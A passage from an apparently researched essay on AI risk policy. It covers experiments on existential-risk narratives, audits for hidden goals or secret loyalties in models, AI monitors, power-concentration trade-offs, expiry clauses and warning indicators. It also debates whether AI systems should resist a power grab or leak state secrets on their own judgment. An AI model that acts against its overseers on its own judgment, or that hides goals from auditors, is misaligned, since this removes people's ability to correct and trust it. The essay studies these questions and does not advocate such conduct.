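Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the first charge is true of public attitudes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi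 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter. The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these items also distracted people, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

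| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and it goes against the charge. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the charge, narrowly missed significance after the same correction and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

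*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as a refutation of the distraction charge and argues that one should generally assume such charges are false. This goes too far, because a foundation that spends a million dollars on one danger has that much less to spend on the other, and participants rating the dangers out of ten faced no such limit. The experiments also measured the effect of five short items, not of years of news coverage.

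Laws depend on what a small number of people work on. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, notes that existential risk had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The ministers who prepared for that summit might otherwise have worked on biased software, or they might have ignored AI. To find out which, researchers would need to compare grants, bills and regulators' staffing before and after extinction risk became prominent. They would also need to work out which money was new, since a donor worried about extinction may never have considered funding anything else in AI.

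Public opinion gives the reverse charge some support, because politicians who follow voters will tend to concentrate on nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners against extinction might therefore win more support by starting with those subjects. But a voter who wants to protect office jobs may not care about the security of AI laboratories, so support won this way might not extend to measures against extinction.

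In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is good advice for newspapers, which can cover both subjects, but people with fixed budgets still have to choose. They can look first for measures that reduce several dangers at once.

### Measures that help at both ends of the range

An outside audit of an AI model could expose hidden goals whether they came from faulty training, which could lead to Case D, or from an executive who secretly made the model loyal to one person, which could lead to Case B or C. The auditor doesn't need to know the source. 80,000 Hours also recommends stronger security inside AI companies, which makes it harder for anyone to tamper with a model, and legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing.

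Audits have a serious weakness when one company's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, because outsiders may be unable to detect a loyalty that the company has hidden well, so auditors will need very capable AI themselves. Barak makes a similar point about governments, whose laws and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than presidents and ministries have. He wants parliaments, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models. An AI monitor can read so many documents that officials could not hide a secret among them. It could also inspect classified files that no human inspector is allowed to see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

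Opinions differ on whether AI systems should resist a power grab. Barak thinks a defence that relies on their good character will fail, because a model inside a secret facility has only the information its users give it, whereas a human clerk can go home, read the news and realise what an order is for. Barak also doesn't want AI systems to decide for themselves when to leak state secrets. However, if machines replace every soldier and clerk, as in Case C, nobody else may be able to refuse.

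80,000 Hours suggests training AI to obey the law, which is a partial answer. Machines trained this way would refuse to help a president cancel an election illegally, while machines that obey whoever holds office would help. Obeying the law is a predictable rule and doesn't require heroism. But it would offer little protection from a government that could rewrite the law first.

### Measures that help at one end

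Public payments and wider ownership of capital would help people in Case A but do little directly to prevent extinction. The two policies differ in how easily a government can reverse them. Suppose the accountant could receive either $12,000 a year or $300,000 in shares that pay 4%. The income is the same, but parliament can cut the payment in an ordinary budget, while it would have to confiscate or heavily tax the shares to take away that income. However, the accountant might sell the shares in a bad year, or they might lose their value in a crash. A country could use both, with a payment as a minimum and shares that people can't sell.

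Remedies for individual dependence, such as unaided practice in schools and AI tutors that give hints, also mainly address milder dystopias. Kulveit and colleagues suggest cultural norms that support human agency, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests and be good enough to compete with other AI systems. Such a delegate might contest a benefits decision for someone who couldn't understand the rules. For institutions, they propose mandatory human oversight, AI systems that people can understand, and progressive taxes on AI revenue.

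At the other end, Barak recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new viruses early, developing vaccines faster and improving protective equipment. These measures would make it harder to kill people with an engineered disease and would also help in natural pandemics, but they wouldn't help people who had lost their income or their vote.

The separation isn't complete. Barak expects a "hot mess" to be much more likely if most people bear the downsides of AI while a few enjoy the gains, so sharing the gains could make a catastrophe less likely. This gives someone worried about extinction a reason to support public payments, though the direct benefit to people without work is a stronger reason.

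### When a safety measure concentrates power

Some measures reduce one danger but increase another. In July 2026, Barak argued in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that many choices about AI lie between control and distribution. Restricting advanced models keeps them from terrorists, but also from nearly everyone else.

Suppose a government reserves the most advanced models for itself and a few approved companies. This lowers the chance that somebody uses AI to cause human extinction by 2100 from 2% to 1%. But the people with access gain an enormous advantage over everyone without it, which raises the chance of Case B by 1.6 percentage points and that of Case C by 0.4. With the earlier losses for the long-run view (1 for extinction, 0.6 for Case B and 1.5 for Case C), the net benefit is:

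0.01 × 1 − (0.016 × 0.6 + 0.004 × 1.5) = 0.01 − 0.0156 = −0.0056

The restriction does more harm than good. It would be worthwhile if it added less than about 1.3 percentage points to the combined chance of Cases B and C, split in the same proportions. If we count only people now alive, the loss from Case B is 0.15, and the same restriction has a small net benefit of 0.0016. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows what supporters and opponents of a restriction would have to estimate.

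Supporters could say that this calculation leaves out a benefit. 80,000 Hours points out that a company without competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety, so concentrated control might reduce the danger from misaligned AI. If concentrated control lowered the chance of extinction by another percentage point, the long-run result would become positive, at 0.0044. But 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the only developer could make everyone more reckless.

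Barak imagines a restriction going wrong in a different way, with a measure against catastrophic misuse leading to a catastrophic war. After a terrorist attack carried out with AI, the American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use. China stops publishing its own models and begins a secret programme. Each country hears rumours about the other's machines, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

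A narrower measure could keep most of the benefit. The government might block help with making pathogens, monitor for attempts to evade the block, and give courts, parliament and independent auditors the strongest models. If this lowered the chance of extinction by 0.8 points and raised the combined chance of Cases B and C by only 0.3 points, the net benefit on the long-run view would be about 0.0057. Barak favours such restrictions, aimed at specific and measurable dangers, and sees blocking requests mainly as a way to gain time for better defences.

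Barak also argues that if AI is reliable enough for secret military work or for training its successors, developers should be able to make it safe enough for the public. This is less convincing, because a secret facility doesn't have millions of users, some of whom look for ways to misuse the model. Barak replies that millions of users also notice faults that could go unseen in secret. He works at OpenAI, which sells access to its models, though he writes that the opinions are his own.

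Monitoring creates a further trade-off with privacy. Without records of conversations, a company can't easily notice that someone is designing a weapon over several weeks, but a company that keeps every record has built much of what the regime in Case C needs. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors read the records, with strict limits on what they may report and how long anyone may store the data. The safety of this arrangement would depend on who could change those limits.

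### Keeping choices open

Nobody can be sure which estimates are right, so it makes sense to prefer measures that people can withdraw. Forethought recommends reauthorisation clauses for major international agreements, particularly those on space resources and the rights of digital minds, so that the agreements lapse unless governments renew them. It also suggests a temporary ban on claiming or settling territory in space, which would postpone a possibly irreversible decision.

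The same method could protect Case A. Suppose the law that lets AI systems run the treasury requires a review after five years. If parliament is busy or divided that year, the review may achieve nothing and the arrangement will continue. With an expiry clause instead, the arrangement ends unless parliament votes to keep it, so its supporters have to make their case again.

An expiry clause is useless if the country can't manage without the system. Parliament would renew the contract every time, however badly the system had performed, because the alternative would be to pay nobody. The law should therefore also require the treasury to keep trained staff and make at least one month's payments without the system before each vote.

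Expiry clauses can also weaken protections. A law that gives auditors access to AI companies could lapse just as the companies became powerful enough to prevent its renewal. A sensible rule would let grants of power expire but keep safeguards against power in force until repealed. Some laws, such as one that creates a strong regulator, both grant power and guard against it. Parliament would have to separate that regulator's emergency powers from its ordinary duties, so that only the emergency powers expired.

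### What to monitor

Nobody has established how much influence a society can lose before the loss becomes dangerous. The thresholds below are rough judgements, meant to prompt an investigation before the evidence is conclusive.

1. **The labour share.** The American figure was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, already a record low. A further fall of five points within five years should cause alarm if real wages were also falling. Falling wages matter because workers can earn more while their share shrinks. The figure can also mislead by staying high, since it includes the pay of executives and star engineers. Most workers could be losing ground while a few thousand people earned enough to hide it.

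2. **The part of public revenue that comes from wages.** This should include taxes on what workers buy with their pay. A fall from 80% to below 50% within ten years would be alarming, especially if a few AI companies supplied most of the rest. But a government that cut taxes on workers and raised them on AI profits would produce the same fall on purpose, perhaps to the workers' benefit. It is therefore important to check whether voters can still remove the government and whether any one company could bankrupt it by leaving.

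3. **Risky reliance in AI conversations.** In the study of Claude, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. It would be alarming if that rate doubled in two years at several companies, among similar users discussing similar subjects. A rise at one company might only mean that it had attracted more vulnerable users or changed the model that rates the conversations. A fall could mislead too, because people who trust an AI system completely may stop mentioning their doubts. Since the companies hold the data, outside researchers need access to check the figures.

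4. **Whether people can still reverse major decisions.** The alarming result is a court or parliament that lawfully orders a change and officials who try to carry it out but can't. A single case in an important institution would justify an urgent inquiry. Ordinary incompetence can look similar, so the inquiry should ask whether trained people with enough time and money could have made the change. A record without failures may only show that nobody has tried anything difficult. Governments might also reverse many small decisions while leaving alone the ones that powerful companies care about.

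When these signs disagree, the ability to reverse decisions should count most. As long as people can act on their decisions, a country with a low labour share can still tax the owners of machines, and one whose citizens rely too much on chatbots can change its schools. A country might go on reporting healthy wages for years after losing this ability.
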